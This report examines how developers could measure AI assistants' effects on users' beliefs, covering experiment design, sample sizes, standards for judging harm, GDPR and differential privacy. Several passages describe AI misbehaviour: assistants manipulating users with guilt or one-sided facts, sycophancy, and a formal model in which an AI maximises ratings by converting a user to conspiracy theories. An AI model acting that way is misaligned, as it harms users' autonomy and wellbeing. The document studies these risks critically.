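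Long studies lose many participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of the chatbot service Character.AI and reached only 439 of them again about a year later. By then 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots, so a survey shown only inside the product would have missed them. To adjust the results for dropout, the researchers used a Heckman correction, which models who is likely to return. The correction depends on assumptions about the people who did not answer the second survey.

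Volunteers who share chat records are an even narrower group. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) follows up an earlier study in which 767 of 2,884 participants completed the research and donated their ChatGPT histories. The follow-up collected 425 histories. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) compares 237 people who donated their chats with others who answered the same survey but did not donate. People with lower well-being and people who confided more in their chatbot were more likely to donate, while the most intensive users were less likely to.

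Dropout is worse when it is unequal, because it can make the groups differ. In the deactivation trial, 86% of the people who gave up AI for two weeks completed the final survey of the main study, compared with 74% of the comparison group. The first group could earn an $80 bonus and the second $5.71, which may explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues adjusted for the unequal dropout and got similar results. A developer could also pay a random sample of the people who ignored its survey well to answer it, and so learn how they differ from those who responded the first time.

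#### Knowing about the study

People who give up AI for an experiment know they have done so, and may expect to feel more sociable. Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by having the comparison group give up AI for one day, so everyone took part in a study about abstaining. But participants still knew how long they had abstained, and they reported their own loneliness.

A test of two model versions is less vulnerable to users' tendency to please the researchers. Users needn't know which version they have, so that tendency should affect both groups about equally. The survey itself can still change people. Asking the claims handler in week one how certain she is about leaving might make her think harder about it, and might weaken the influence the developer wants to measure. The developer can check for this effect by giving the opening survey to only a random half of each group. How much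 users must know before they take part is a question of consent, which should be discussed with privacy.

#### Effects on other people

An assistant can affect people who never use it. If it advises the claims handler to confront her manager and this upsets the manager, a survey of users will miss that effect. Influence that spreads also weakens the comparison between groups. If users with a new feature repeat its advice to friends in the holdout group, both groups change and the difference between them shrinks.

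Chen and colleagues tested for this in the hospital experiment by randomising doctors into two groups before randomising patients. In one group, half of the doctors' patients had access to the chatbot. In the other, none did. Chen and colleagues compared patients without access across the two groups and found no difference. But only 17% of the patients with access used the chatbot, so even in the first group fewer than one patient in ten had consulted it before arriving. Doctors might change their habits if most patients did. A developer could run a similar test by assigning a feature to whole workplaces or schools, but it would have far fewer units to compare.

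#### No untouched control group

Experiments that compare AI with no AI are getting harder to run. The research nonprofit METR (2026) has tried to measure how AI affects the speed of experienced programmers by allowing it on a random selection of their tasks and forbidding it on the rest. In its first study, in early 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer. In the second, which began that August, more programmers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without it.

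The programmers who took part in both studies now appeared to be 18% faster with AI, but the margin of error ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI were no longer in the experiment. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

Deactivation trials take AI away from existing users instead of introducing it to new ones, so they remain possible when nearly everyone has an assistant. Zhao and colleagues studied 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical tasks, and randomly assigned them either to go without AI for two weeks or to a comparison group. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the group without AI. That group also reported seeing more people in person, but no improvement in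 mood or general well-being. Some said they had asked relatives or colleagues for help they would normally have sought from AI.

This is rare experimental evidence about AI assistants as a whole, but it covers only people who would accept $40 a week to stop using them. People who depend on an assistant for company might refuse, and they are among the users developers should worry about most. People who gave up AI two weeks ago may also differ from people who never used it.

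#### Changes to the model

A model can change before a study of it is finished. Change.org spent 26 weeks testing versions of its writing tool before the full launch, and the effects on petitions varied as it changed the instructions. Corpus and colleagues used only the eleven weeks that followed, when the model and its instructions stayed the same.

A developer could keep a small random group of users on an old model for a year, but those users would miss improvements, and the developer would have to end the comparison if the old model turned out to be unsafe. It could instead treat each update as a new experiment lasting a few weeks. That is practical, but the effects measured over those short periods may not add up to the effect of using an assistant for a year.

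#### Short-term measures

Developers deciding whether to release an update next month can't wait a year for results, so they will rely on early measures. These can mislead them about which effects will last. During the hospital experiment, prescriptions fell by more than diagnostic testing rose. In the months afterwards, the reduction in prescriptions faded, while diagnostic testing remained 1.6 percentage points higher among patients who had been offered the chatbot. Chen and colleagues call this evidence suggestive.

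An early measure deserves trust only if it has predicted later effects in past experiments. A developer that surveyed users one week and six months after each of twenty updates could check whether the updates with large early effects also had large later effects. A strong correlation among individual users wouldn't be enough, because the people who feel worst after a week may also feel worst after six months whatever assistant they use.

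### How many people would a developer need?

Chance limits even a perfect experiment. For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2(z_a + z_b)² s² / d²

Here d is the smallest difference in average belief that the developer wants to detect, and s is the standard deviation, a measure of how much people's answers vary. The value of z_a depends on how often the developer is willing to report an effect that doesn't exist, and is 1.96 at the usual 5%. The value of z_b depends on the experiment's power, which is how often it should detect a real effect of size d, and is 0.84 at the usual 80%.

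If a belief is measured from 0 to 100 with a standard deviation of 25, the developer needs about 9,800/d² people in each group. The two z values add up to 2.80, and 2 × 2.80² × 25² is roughly 9,800.

| Difference in average belief | People per group | People per group, using earlier answers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 1,100 | 390 |
| 0.5 points | 39,000 | 14,000 |
| 0.01 points | 98 million | 35 million |

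The last column assumes that the developer also asked everyone before the experiment and that the earlier and later answers have a correlation of 0.8. Adjusting for the earlier answers then removes 64% of the variation (0.8 squared), so the required number also falls by 64%.

A developer could use a modest survey to detect a three-point effect, which is close to the same-day difference between the two versions of GPT-4o in the political trials. Roughly half a point of that might remain after ten months. Detecting half a point takes 36 times as many people, because halving an effect quadruples the sample needed. If one user in twenty completes the survey, getting 39,000 answers per group requires inviting about 780,000 users per group.

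Encouragement designs need far more participants. If only 17% of people accept an offer, as at the hospital, the average effect across everyone who received it is 17% of the effect on those who accepted, and the required sample grows about 35-fold. Detecting a 3-point effect on those who accepted would then require about 38,000 people per group.

Advertisers face a worse version of the same problem. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of individual customers' purchases was commonly ten times the average, since most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot. With that much variation, detecting a 5% increase in sales takes about 630,000 people per group. Answers on a belief scale vary much less relative to their average, so one survey answer is more informative than one customer's sales record. But advertisers get sales records for everyone automatically, while developers have to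 persuade each person to answer. An earlier version of Lewis and Rao's paper was titled *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, which would be too pessimistic about measuring effects on average beliefs.

Experiments like those used in advertising would probably miss rare harm. Suppose a feature shifts the beliefs of one user in a thousand by 10 points and doesn't affect the rest. The average moves by 0.01 points, and the developer needs 98 million people in each group to detect the change. A product with 100 million users wouldn't have enough people for the experiment, even though the feature would affect 100,000 of them. Even an experiment of that size would be unreliable, because a tiny bias could produce a change as large as the feature's effect. If one extra respondent in 2,500 came from people who score 25 points above the average, the result would move by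 the same 0.01 points.

Breaking the average down by age or mental health could reveal harm concentrated in a group the developer can identify. But Li and colleagues warn that such analyses can produce unreliable findings. If the developer checks enough subgroups, one will look harmed by chance. The developer would have to name the groups in advance and recruit enough people from each.

Counting harmed people requires far fewer participants than averaging everyone's answers. Suppose a developer could recognise severe cases, such as someone who has come to believe that their family is conspiring against them, and that one user in a thousand develops such a problem within a few months whichever assistant they use. If a new feature doubled that rate, the developer could detect the increase with about 23,500 people per group, provided it found every case. Detecting the 0.01-point shift would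 take roughly 4,000 times as many people.

The gain depends on accurate detection. If the developer's method also wrongly flagged 1% of unharmed users, false alarms would outnumber real cases, and the number of users needed would rise to about 180,000 per group. A classifier that reads chats is therefore not enough on its own. Someone qualified also has to contact samples of flagged and unflagged users to learn how many the classifier wrongly flags and how many it misses.

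Complaints like the one Allan Brooks sent to OpenAI can help a developer decide which kinds of cases to count when comparing its randomly assigned groups.

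## Which changes of belief should count as harm?

An experiment can show that an assistant changed people's beliefs, but somebody still has to decide whether the change was good or bad. Researchers have proposed several standards for making that judgment. Most work well for matters of fact but are hard to apply to politics and private life.

Here are three invented cases. A patient with a cold believes that antibiotics will cure it. The assistant explains, correctly, that they don't work against viruses, and adds that only a selfish person would ask a doctor for them. He changes his mind. A voter asks about the corporate tax rate, gets accurate facts that mostly favour raising it, and switches to the party that wants to raise it. Over several months, a husband tells the assistant about his quarrels with his wife. The assistant sympathises and calls her behaviour inconsiderate, and he leaves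 her. When the developer surveys the three users six months later, all say they are glad of the change.

### Whether the belief is true

The simplest standard is accuracy. The patient has replaced a false belief with a true one, and a developer could measure such changes with questions that have known answers.

The developer could also check the voter's factual beliefs about the tax, such as how much money it raises. It could not check her vote in the same way, because that also depends on how much she cares about public services compared with business investment. Even if all her beliefs are true, the assistant may have misled her by leaving out facts on the other side. The developer has only the husband's account of the quarrels, and even an accurate view of his marriage would not settle whether he should stay in it.

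### Whether the assistant manipulated the user

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion from manipulation. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to impair a person's ability to decide.

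Rational persuasion and manipulation can both lead to outcome harm, which results from what the person goes on to believe or do. For example, good reasons may persuade someone to give a child a nutritious meal when they don't know that the child is allergic to an ingredient. Only manipulation causes process harm, which is the damage manipulation itself does to a person's autonomy, even if nothing bad follows.

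The assistant used guilt to persuade the patient, which is a process harm, but the persuasion left him better off. El-Sayed and colleagues regard manipulation as a wrong that other considerations can sometimes outweigh, so the assistant was at fault for the remark about selfishness, even though it helped him reach the truth. The voter's case depends on whether a one-sided list is manipulative. Cherry-picking is one of the mechanisms the researchers want developers to look for, but every answer leaves something out. In the husband's case, the assistant's sympathy may have built trust, which makes people both more receptive to good arguments and easier to manipulate.

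El-Sayed and colleagues concede that the distinction is hard to maintain in practice. A fitness coach may cite sound research on exercise while shaming a client about their body. They still prefer to focus on process, partly because outcomes vary so much from person to person. Advice to count calories may help one user and endanger another who is already underweight. People also agree more widely that manipulation is wrong than they do about which outcomes are bad.

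These are good reasons for output testing, since a developer can look for manipulation in replies without measuring users' beliefs or behaviour. But this testing would miss honest advice that turned out badly. Experiments by Akbulut and colleagues also showed that the number of manipulative replies is a poor guide to how much an assistant influences users. Their results do not show which changes were harmful. Participants may have responded to good arguments as well as manipulative ones, which is why the researchers named their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy".

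### Whether the user approves later

A developer could let users judge by asking them afterwards whether they are glad of the change. All three people are glad, so all three changes would count as good, but the assistant's influence may also have produced their approval.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, present a mathematical model of an AI system that can change what a person wants. In one example, the system can show a man, Bob, conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially rates being shown them at −100, but once he becomes a conspiracy theorist, he rates it at +100. Converting him therefore scores −100 at the first step and +100 at every later one. If the system maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step, it does best by converting him when there are three or more steps. If only his final opinion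 counts, converting him is best even over a single step.

Judging changes by what people wanted at the start has the opposite fault, because it can favour preferences that are bad for them, such as the patient's initial wish for antibiotics. A therapy chatbot that served a user's initial preferences might reinforce unhealthy patterns of thought that the user would later have questioned.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find that each either permits influence that seems wrong or forbids too much. The most cautious rule allows the system to act only in ways that every version of the person, before or after any change, would consider at least as good as doing nothing. This rule might permit the assistant's influence on the patient, since he wanted to recover all along. But the voter and the husband might have objected beforehand to being changed, and then the assistant could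 not have discussed these subjects in any way that risked changing either person.

A developer could instead ask what users would approve of if they thought carefully. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its assistant to behave, says that relying on Claude is acceptable if the person "would endorse [it] on reflection". On reflection, the husband might realise that the assistant had heard only his side. But nobody can observe what he would conclude after ideal reflection, so someone has to guess. A company that makes this guess risks imposing its own idea of what is good for people, which the document warns Claude not to do.

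Regret is more informative than approval. If the husband says that he wishes he hadn't listened, he is saying so despite the assistant's influence.

### Whether the change fits the user's values

Sharma and colleagues, who measured disempowerment potential in Claude conversations, judge influence partly by the user's own values, meaning the principles that guide a person across many situations. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant would distort the decision if it misinformed the person about the forest's wildlife, pressured them into ranking jobs above nature, or drafted a public comment that did not express their view.

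This standard permits a lot of influence. Sharma and colleagues don't consider it harmful in itself to defer to an assistant, or to lose a skill such as navigating by the stars once a person has GPS. The patient's new belief serves his health, which he already valued. The voter's change is acceptable if the assistant helped her see that the other party shares her long-standing concern for public services, but not if it pressured her into caring about different things. The husband's case depends on what he values in a marriage, which he may never have told the assistant.

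A developer could survey users about their values beforehand, but people also change their values for good reasons. The voter might accept a sound argument for giving more weight to future generations. To decide whether her new values are her own, the developer would have to look at how she came to hold them, which again raises the problem of separating persuasion from manipulation.

### Whether informed discussion would have the same effect

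A deliberative poll is designed to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had time to study it. The organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing materials. Participants then discuss the issue in small groups and question experts who disagree with each other. Afterwards, the organisers survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s.

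*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses these polls as a standard for judging AI influence. Other things being equal, it treats an assistant's influence as more desirable if the assistant moves opinion in the same direction as deliberation did. People who disagree about which policies are right can still accept this standard if they agree that deliberation is a fair way to change one's mind.

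*DeliberationBench* uses four American polls from 2019 to 2023, with a total of 2,460 participants and 65 proposals. Twenty-nine proposals were about taxes, benefits, voting and energy, including a cut in the corporate tax rate from 21% to 15%. The other 36 were about how chatbots should behave.

They then recruited 4,088 Americans, who rated proposals on one topic from 0 to 10, talked to one of six models and rated the proposals again. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5, Llama 4 Scout and Grok 4. About three-quarters of participants discussed the topic and the rest discussed travel. Unlike the models in most of the persuasion trials, these had no instructions to persuade anyone.

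For each proposal, Hewitt and colleagues compared the average change after the chats with the average change in the original poll. The two tended to go in the same direction. If there were no real relationship, chance would produce one this strong about 2% of the time for the political proposals and 1% for those about chatbots. They found no detectable relationship among people who had discussed travel, so the effect came from discussing the topic, not merely from using a chatbot.

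About 44% of the people who discussed the topic said the conversation had changed their views. Their ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot proposals, counting moves in either direction. Part of this movement is probably noise, since people rarely give exactly the same rating twice. The six models had similar effects on opinion, even though participants found some much more accurate and enjoyable than others.

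Deliberation narrowed the average gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points in the polls on American politics, but the chats did not narrow it. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be the reason, because a model is more likely than a political opponent to tell people what they want to hear. They did not test this explanation.

We can learn little about any one person from this method. If Americans who discuss corporate tax with an assistant move in the same direction as the poll, that is some reassurance about the assistant, but the voter may still have changed her mind for a bad reason. In *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, Kroner Dale, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt acknowledge that a model could move people in the "right" direction with faulty arguments. For the patient, medical evidence is a better standard than a poll. The method can't be used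 for the husband, because a random sample of citizens couldn't deliberate about his marriage.

People can also reasonably reject the standard itself. Experts have to choose the briefing materials, and Hewitt and colleagues admit that nobody can do this with a "view from nowhere". They add that the method comes from Western liberal democratic thought and that people from other traditions may not share its assumptions. Polls also go out of date, which is why Hewitt and colleagues left out questions on immigration. An assistant might do better than a poll by giving people relevant information that the organisers missed.

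For reasons like these, the researchers don't want developers to train models to match the polls. They would instead treat a correlation of zero or below as a reason to investigate. This use of the benchmark is sensible because it assumes only that deliberation usually improves opinions.

### True beliefs without the thinking

An assistant can also lead someone to a true belief by fair means while doing all the thinking for them. In *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction*, Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt (2026) call this belief offloading, or leaving the work of forming, keeping or revising a belief to an outside source. By their definition, the person must hold the belief because of what the assistant said, act on it, and continue to be guided by it later and in other situations. Someone who asks for the arguments on each side and then makes up their own mind has delegated only the research,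 which isn't belief offloading.

One of their examples resembles the husband's case. A user asks for help wording a message to a partner, and the assistant adds that the partner has been inconsiderate. The user believes this and starts an argument, and the belief shapes later decisions about the relationship.

Guingrich and colleagues raise several concerns that apply even when the belief a user adopts is true. People may be unable to explain in their own terms why they hold it. If millions of people rely on a few models, their opinions and arguments may become more alike, and the companies behind the models gain power over what people think. The paper develops a theory but does not measure these effects, leaving their size and direction as open questions.

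People have always taken most of their beliefs from others. A patient who trusts an assistant about antibiotics is in much the same position as one who trusts a pharmacist, and he is better off than when he relied on his own reasoning, so it is hard to call the change a harm. The risk is that if he habitually accepts whatever the assistant tells him, a faulty update to the assistant could give him false beliefs just as easily.

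Offloading is more serious for the voter. Elections are supposed to combine many people's judgments, and a million voters who adopt one model's opinion add little more than a single judgment. To look for offloading, a developer could ask users for their reasons and test whether strong contrary evidence still changes their minds. It could also check whether users' opinions are becoming more alike. In *DeliberationBench*, opinions became slightly more spread out after the chats, but conversations of about ten minutes can't show what years of reliance would do.

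### Who should choose the standard?

If OpenAI decided that the voter's change of mind was an improvement and trained ChatGPT to encourage more like it, the company would be campaigning. It would also be taking a side if it treated her change as an error to prevent. Developers have their own interests too, for instance in what users think about regulating AI. Hewitt and colleagues suggest particular concern when a model's influence departs from the polls in a way that benefits its developer.

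A developer can't avoid the problem by making its assistant perfectly neutral. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that a moderate view is still a political position and that silence favours whichever side is already stronger. They think developers should aim for approximate neutrality instead. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, aim and effect. Rawls thought neutrality of effect impossible. If he was right, an assistant that treats both parties fairly may still change votes, for example because the facts favour one party more than people had realised. A measured shift towards one party therefore doesn't prove bias.

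A developer could avoid some of these judgments by reporting the size and direction of changes without grading them. It might report that users who discussed corporate tax became two points more favourable to raising it, and let readers decide whether that is a problem. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring both size and direction, including whether people become more or less sure of an opinion without switching sides, and whether they move away from the AI's position. Fisher and colleagues list being open about a system's bias as one way to approximate neutrality.

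Reporting changes in belief without grading them would be better than letting a company score its users' politics, but someone would still have to decide which beliefs to ask about and how to word the questions. Critics would grade the published figures anyway, and the developer's easiest defence would be to train its assistant to leave opinions unchanged. Kroner Dale and colleagues warn that rewarding models for leaving opinions unchanged could lead them to stop users from changing their minds even when users want to. The developer would also have to decide for itself whether a change was bad enough to withdraw an update.

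It makes sense to use different standards for different subjects. Developers can grade beliefs about well-established facts, and can treat manipulation as a fault whatever the subject. For political opinions, they should publish the results without grading them and let an outside body choose the questions, perhaps after a deliberative poll on what to measure. They shouldn't score private decisions like the husband's, though they can ask people whether they felt pressured or have regrets.

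Developers can still count severe cases as harm despite these disagreements. If a user comes to believe, falsely, that their family is plotting against them, the belief is harmful even if the user stands by it.

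## What would monitoring cost in privacy, and could the data be misused?

To count the users who have come to believe that their family is plotting against them, a developer has to find out who they are. Measuring average effects is much less intrusive. About 2,200 volunteers are enough to detect a three-point difference in belief between two versions of an assistant, so a large developer could measure this without monitoring almost all of its users. It can also publish the averages safely with little loss of accuracy. The greater risks come from collecting and linking the data, and from the commercial and political value of knowing which answers change people's minds.

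### What each design reveals

Statistics about chats are the least intrusive, because the developer already holds the chats and a system such as Clio can summarise them without showing them to staff. Software still has to process chats about illness, sex and politics, and the people who wrote them may not know this. *Post-Deployment Observability as a Foundation for Well-Being-Aligned Human–AI Co-Evolution* (Skumanich and Kim, 2026) proposes monitoring of this kind under strict limits. The developer would look for patterns across the whole system, such as a sudden jump in the volume of output, without building profiles or following anyone from one session to the next. It therefore could not compare anyone's beliefs before and after an update.

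A voluntary survey can ask about equally private matters, but people know what they are disclosing and can skip a question.

Linking the survey to users' chats would intrude much more on their privacy, because people type far more than they remember. Min and colleagues built simulated users from the chat histories of volunteers, who had donated a median of 364 sessions each. A language model extracted facts about the volunteers from these sessions, and human reviewers judged about 84% of a sample of those facts to be faithful to the chats. The volunteers had consented and the researchers removed identifying details, but a developer could run the same kind of extraction on any account.

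Chats also contain information about other people. The husband who left his wife had described her behaviour to the assistant for months without her consent.

The most intrusive design would track what users do on other websites. The developer could learn that someone had applied for a job, joined a party, opened a dating profile or booked an appointment at a clinic. Part of the technology is already in place, as European businesses have been able to install OpenAI's advertising pixel since 31 August 2026. Tracking gives better evidence of behaviour than users' own reports, but few users would expect to be tracked on other websites because they asked an assistant a question.

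### Beliefs that a developer infers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal basis for any use of personal data. Consent is one such basis, and the company's "legitimate interests" are another if the person's rights don't outweigh them.

Some kinds of data have extra protection. The GDPR's *Article 9 Processing of special categories of personal data* prohibits the use of data that reveal political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, health, sex life or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent for specified purposes. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 9* lists the other exceptions, which include research and statistics but not legitimate interest.

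A developer that monitors beliefs will often have to infer them, and the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that inferences can count as sensitive data. In a Lithuanian case about anti-corruption declarations, officials had to name their partners, and the authorities published the information online. Inside Privacy's *Special Category Data by Inference* explains that the court treated a partner's name as sensitive because readers could deduce the official's sexual orientation from it. According to Wyrick Robbins' *Special Category Edition*, the ruling covers facts that someone can work out by "deduction or cross-referencing". A developer could infer the politics of the voter who asked about corporate tax even if she never named a party. A record that she had become more favourable to raising the tax would probably fall under Article 9 too.

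In 2023 the court applied the same reasoning to Facebook's parent company, Meta, which collected data about its users' activity elsewhere on the web. IAPP's *Is this the end of consent-less tracking by online platforms* explains that visits to a gay dating site, a political party's site or a health site can all reveal protected information. The court ruled, in the judgment published as FRA's *CJEU Case C-252/21/ Judgement*, that the information is protected whether it concerns the user or someone else, and that people do not make their interests public merely by visiting such a site. The law firm Fieldfisher's *The CJEU's judgement in Meta Platforms Inc v Bundeskartellamt* adds that neither the purpose of the collection nor the accuracy of the data matters. A developer therefore could not avoid Article 9 by arguing that it was monitoring for safety, or that its classifier's inferences might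 be wrong.

The court also doubted that Meta's interest in improving its product could justify this tracking, given the scale of the tracking and what users would reasonably expect. Preventing psychological harm is a better reason than improving a product, and people may well expect a developer to study chats on its own service. But they would be as surprised as Facebook's users were to learn that the developer was tracking them elsewhere.

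The table shows how these rules most likely apply to outcome monitoring, though courts might disagree, and suggests what a developer should ask its users.

| Design | Likely legal basis in Europe | What to ask users |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics about chats | Legitimate interests for ordinary topics; perhaps the research and statistics exception for sensitive ones | Clear notice and an easy way to opt out |
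| Voluntary survey | Consent, which must be explicit for politics, health or sexuality | Permission for each survey |
| Chats linked to a survey | Explicit consent | Separate permission that specifies which chats and for how long |
| Tracking on other sites | Explicit consent, and consent to any cookie used | Separate permission that names the kinds of site and is easy to withdraw |

European law may soon become more permissive. On 21 October, EU member states announced their position on changes to the GDPR in the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to *AI* (2026), an article by noyb, a privacy campaign group that strongly opposes the change, the text would presume that companies have an overriding legitimate interest in using personal data "in the context of AI". Users could object in some cases, but companies would not have to ask first. A more neutral account, White's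 *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, describes the text as clarifying the lawful grounds for using data in AI training, with safeguards. The text would also allow companies to train models on sensitive data.

Article 9 would probably still apply to much outcome monitoring, because studying users is different from training a model. The governments also want to let websites measure their audiences without asking for cookie consent, but finding out whether an assistant changed someone's behaviour goes well beyond counting visitors. These proposals are not yet law. When the governments announced their position, the European Parliament had not settled its own, and the two sides must negotiate once it has.

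### Facebook's experiments on its users

Facebook has run large experiments on its users without asking them. On the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, it showed about 60 million adults a reminder to vote, with pictures of friends who said they had voted. Smaller random groups saw the reminder without the pictures, or no reminder. *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization* (Bond et al., 2012) used public voting records for some of these users to estimate that the messages produced about 340,000 extra votes.

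A second experiment caused far more anger. For a week in January 2012, Facebook hid some posts from the news feeds of 689,003 users. Some users saw fewer positive posts and some saw fewer negative ones, while control groups lost posts at random. *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014) reports that when people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own posts fell by about 0.1 percentage points. Word counts are a crude guide to what people feel.

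Software counted the words, so the researchers never read anyone's posts. They argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Critics objected that users had agreed only to those terms and that the study had no meaningful outside ethical review, according to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*. Cornell University, where two of the researchers worked, had decided that its review board had no role because Facebook ran the experiment for its own purposes. The journal's editor-in-chief, Verma, noted in an *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that a private company did not have to follow the federal rules on research with human subjects. He was still concerned that Facebook might not have fully followed the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting people opt out.

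The researchers protected the privacy of the posts quite well. Critics cared more that a company had tried to change people's moods without asking them, and a developer could repeat that mistake even if it kept its data completely secure.

A reasonable defence of such experiments is that companies change their products constantly, and testing a change on a random half of users exposes fewer people to it than releasing it to everyone. The bioethicist Michelle Meyer has used the term "A/B illusion" for objecting to the test but accepting the untested change. This is a good argument for randomly assigning users to two versions of an assistant when the developer would be willing to release either. It doesn't justify giving people a version the developer suspects is harmful, or linking their chats to questions about their politics.

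For studies of Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 American presidential election, Meta and outside academics recruited volunteers who agreed to take surveys, share data about their activity and have their feeds changed. For one analysis they also used aggregated data on about 208 million American users, without asking each of them. An AI developer could sensibly make the same division, using aggregated data to study broad patterns and getting explicit consent before tracking or experimenting on a person's beliefs.

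Asking for consent doesn't have to spoil the experiment. A developer can tell volunteers that they will answer surveys about their opinions and may receive different versions of the assistant, with the details explained afterwards. Until then, the developer can withhold which version each person had and which opinion it expected to change, just as doctors in a drug trial don't tell patients who is taking the placebo.

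### Publishing averages without exposing anyone

A minimum group size is the simplest protection for published results, but people can get around it by comparing averages. Suppose the claims handler and 19 colleagues in her office rate how much they want to leave, from 0 to 100, and the developer publishes averages only for groups of ten or more. The average for all 20 is 50. After she resigns, the developer publishes the average of the same answers for the 19 who remain, which is 48. The 20 answers add up to 1,000 and the other 19 people's to 912, so her former manager can work out that she answered 88.

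Differential privacy prevents this by adding calibrated random noise to the published figures. Its definition compares two sets of answers, D and D′, that differ in one person's answer. If M is the procedure for producing the published figure, then for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives people stronger protection. When ε is 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so changing one person's answer can make any result at most 2.7 times as likely. If the manager initially thought the claims handler was equally likely to have answered 20 or 88, one figure protected this way could raise his confidence in the right answer to at most 73%.

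Adding noise reduces accuracy only slightly when the group is reasonably large. With 1,000 people and answers scored from 0 to 100, one person can change the average by at most 100/1,000, or 0.1 points. The developer draws the noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 0.1/ε, which is a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. The standard deviation of the noise is √2 times that scale, or about 0.14 points when ε is 1. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 25, the sampling error is 25/√1,000, or about 0.79 points, and the noise increases the total uncertainty by less than 2%.

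| People in the group | Sampling error, in points | Added noise when ε is 1, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.6 | 7.1 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.79 | 0.14 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.014 |

In an office of 20, the noise would hide the claims handler's answer along with almost everything else the survey could show.

Protecting counts of severe cases also takes little noise. One person can change a count by at most one, so the added noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4 cases. In a group of 23,500 people, a feature that doubled a rate of one in a thousand would raise the expected number of cases from about 24 to 47, an increase far larger than the noise.

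The developer can publish only a limited number of figures, because the values of ε add up. To publish 100 averages from the same 1,000 people while keeping the total ε at 1, it would have to use an ε of 0.01 for each. The noise on each average would then be about 14 points, too much for the averages to be useful. More efficient accounting methods reduce the noise, but the developer still has to choose which results it most needs to publish.

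Differential privacy does not hide what is true of a group. If the survey shows that people who discuss their jobs with an assistant are more likely to resign, an employer may draw conclusions about an employee who never took part. Adding noise to the published figures also does not protect the original answers, which the developer still holds.

### Keeping the original data out of the developer's hands

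The user's phone could add the noise before sending an answer, so the developer would never receive the true answer. But each answer would need enough noise to hide it on its own, with a standard deviation of about 141 points. Averaging 1,000 such answers leaves noise of about 4.5 points instead of 0.14. To be as precise as an ordinary survey, the study would need 33 times as many people, so detecting a three-point effect would take about 36,000 people per group instead of 1,100. On-device processing also adds little privacy for chats already on the developer's servers.

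#### Measurement in the browser

*Attribution Level 1* (2026), a web standard proposed by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), adds noise only once, to the total, so it loses much less accuracy than adding noise to each person's data would. The W3C is designing it for advertisements, but an AI developer could adapt it. Suppose the developer wants to know whether a new version of its assistant leads more people to sign petitions. Each user's browser stores a note of which version they have. When someone signs, the petition site requests an encrypted report from the browser. The browser sends a valid report whether or not it has a relevant note, so the site learns nothing about that person from it. A separate aggregation service adds up many reports, adds noise and returns only the totals, which the petition site can share with the developer. The browser also limits how much each site can learn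 about its user over time.

W3C's design can count a treatment group and a control group separately, but it cannot keep people in the same group across websites. This limitation matters less to an AI developer, which can assign its own account holders to groups.

The system records only what happens in a single browser, so it would miss someone who chats on a phone and signs on a laptop. It also needs the other site to cooperate.

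Nobody can rely on this standard yet. W3C's *Private Advertising Technology Working Group Charter* (2024) gave an expected completion date of the third quarter of 2025, but the standard's 10 September 2026 version is still a working draft. According to W3C TAG's *WG New Spec*, a 2026 request for technical review, the teams behind the Chrome, Firefox and Safari browser engines had all written early code for private attribution but had not formally commented on the proposal. Digiday's *WTF* describes wide adoption as uncertain.

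Critics in the advertising industry also object to giving browser makers so much control over measurement, as in AdExchanger's *What Happens When The Attribution Cartel Meets Advertising’s Halo Effect?* (2026). The objection is especially strong for AI assistants because Google makes both Chrome and Gemini.

#### Panels and outside custodians

In an opt-in panel, only people who agree have their data linked, though the results may not apply to everyone else. An independent custodian, such as a university archive, could hold the panel's survey answers while the developer kept the chats. Researchers would combine the two on a secure system and take away only totals with noise added.

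The custodian would still depend on the developer for complete and accurate chat records. In the 2020 election studies, Meta kept control of the raw data, and Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, called this "independence by permission". An outside custodian is therefore better at keeping answers from the developer than at checking the records the developer provides.

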